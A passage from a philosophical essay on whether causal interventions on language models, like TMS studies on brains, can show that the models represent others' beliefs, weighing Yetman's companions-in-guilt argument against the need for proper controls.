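Yetman replies to the problem of backup causes by arguing that every science relying on interventions faces it, which philosophers call a companions-in-guilt argument. Yetman makes the same argument about interventions that change two contents sharing one vehicle, and points out that neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret the results of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). Scientists respond to such problems by designing better controls rather than abandoning interventions.

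The comparison with neuroscience is fair. If anything, interventions on brains are harder to interpret, because researchers who intervene on a model at least know exactly which numbers they changed. Pascual-Leone, Walsh and Rothwell (2000), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation in cognitive neuroscience*, argued that the method was useful even though researchers did not know which parts of the tissue were most sensitive to the pulses, or whether the effects came from the stimulated site or from distant regions connected to it. Some of that uncertainty remains, since *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) describes the right temporoparietal junction's interactions with other regions during moral judgment as not fully understood. This junction is also active when people redirect their attention, so disrupting it may affect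 more than one process.

Yetman's argument doesn't cover every doubt about models, and at least two need their own controls. One is that distributed alignment search (DAS) can settle on a dormant pathway. Young and colleagues didn't run such a search. They chose a region from earlier research and compared it with a neighbouring one. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps also doesn't apply to these stimulation and lesion studies, because they don't match the brain to an algorithm.

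A sceptic who concludes from this shared problem that both fields have weak evidence is partly right. If disrupting the right junction doesn't establish that it represents Grace's belief, then merely changing a model's answer with a swap doesn't establish that the model represents Anna's. But dismissing the causal findings goes too far, because Young and colleagues' control site and Steele and colleagues' random subspaces rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. How much weight each result deserves depends on controls like these, so the results have to be judged individually rather than by the general argument.

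Interventions also play different roles in the study of humans and of language models. We believe that humans attribute beliefs to one another because people explain, deceive, console and correct one another every day, and because we know from our own experience what it is like to think about someone else's mistake. Few people believe it because of TMS experiments. If all the stimulation studies turned out to be wrong, scientists would know less about where in the brain this happens but would have no reason to doubt that it happens. For a language model, right answers are much weaker evidence, because the model might have learned shortcuts from its training text. Interventions therefore have to help establish whether the model attributes beliefs at all, as well as how. Yetman's argument supports using them for that purpose, but it gives no reason to be as confident about models as we are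 about people.
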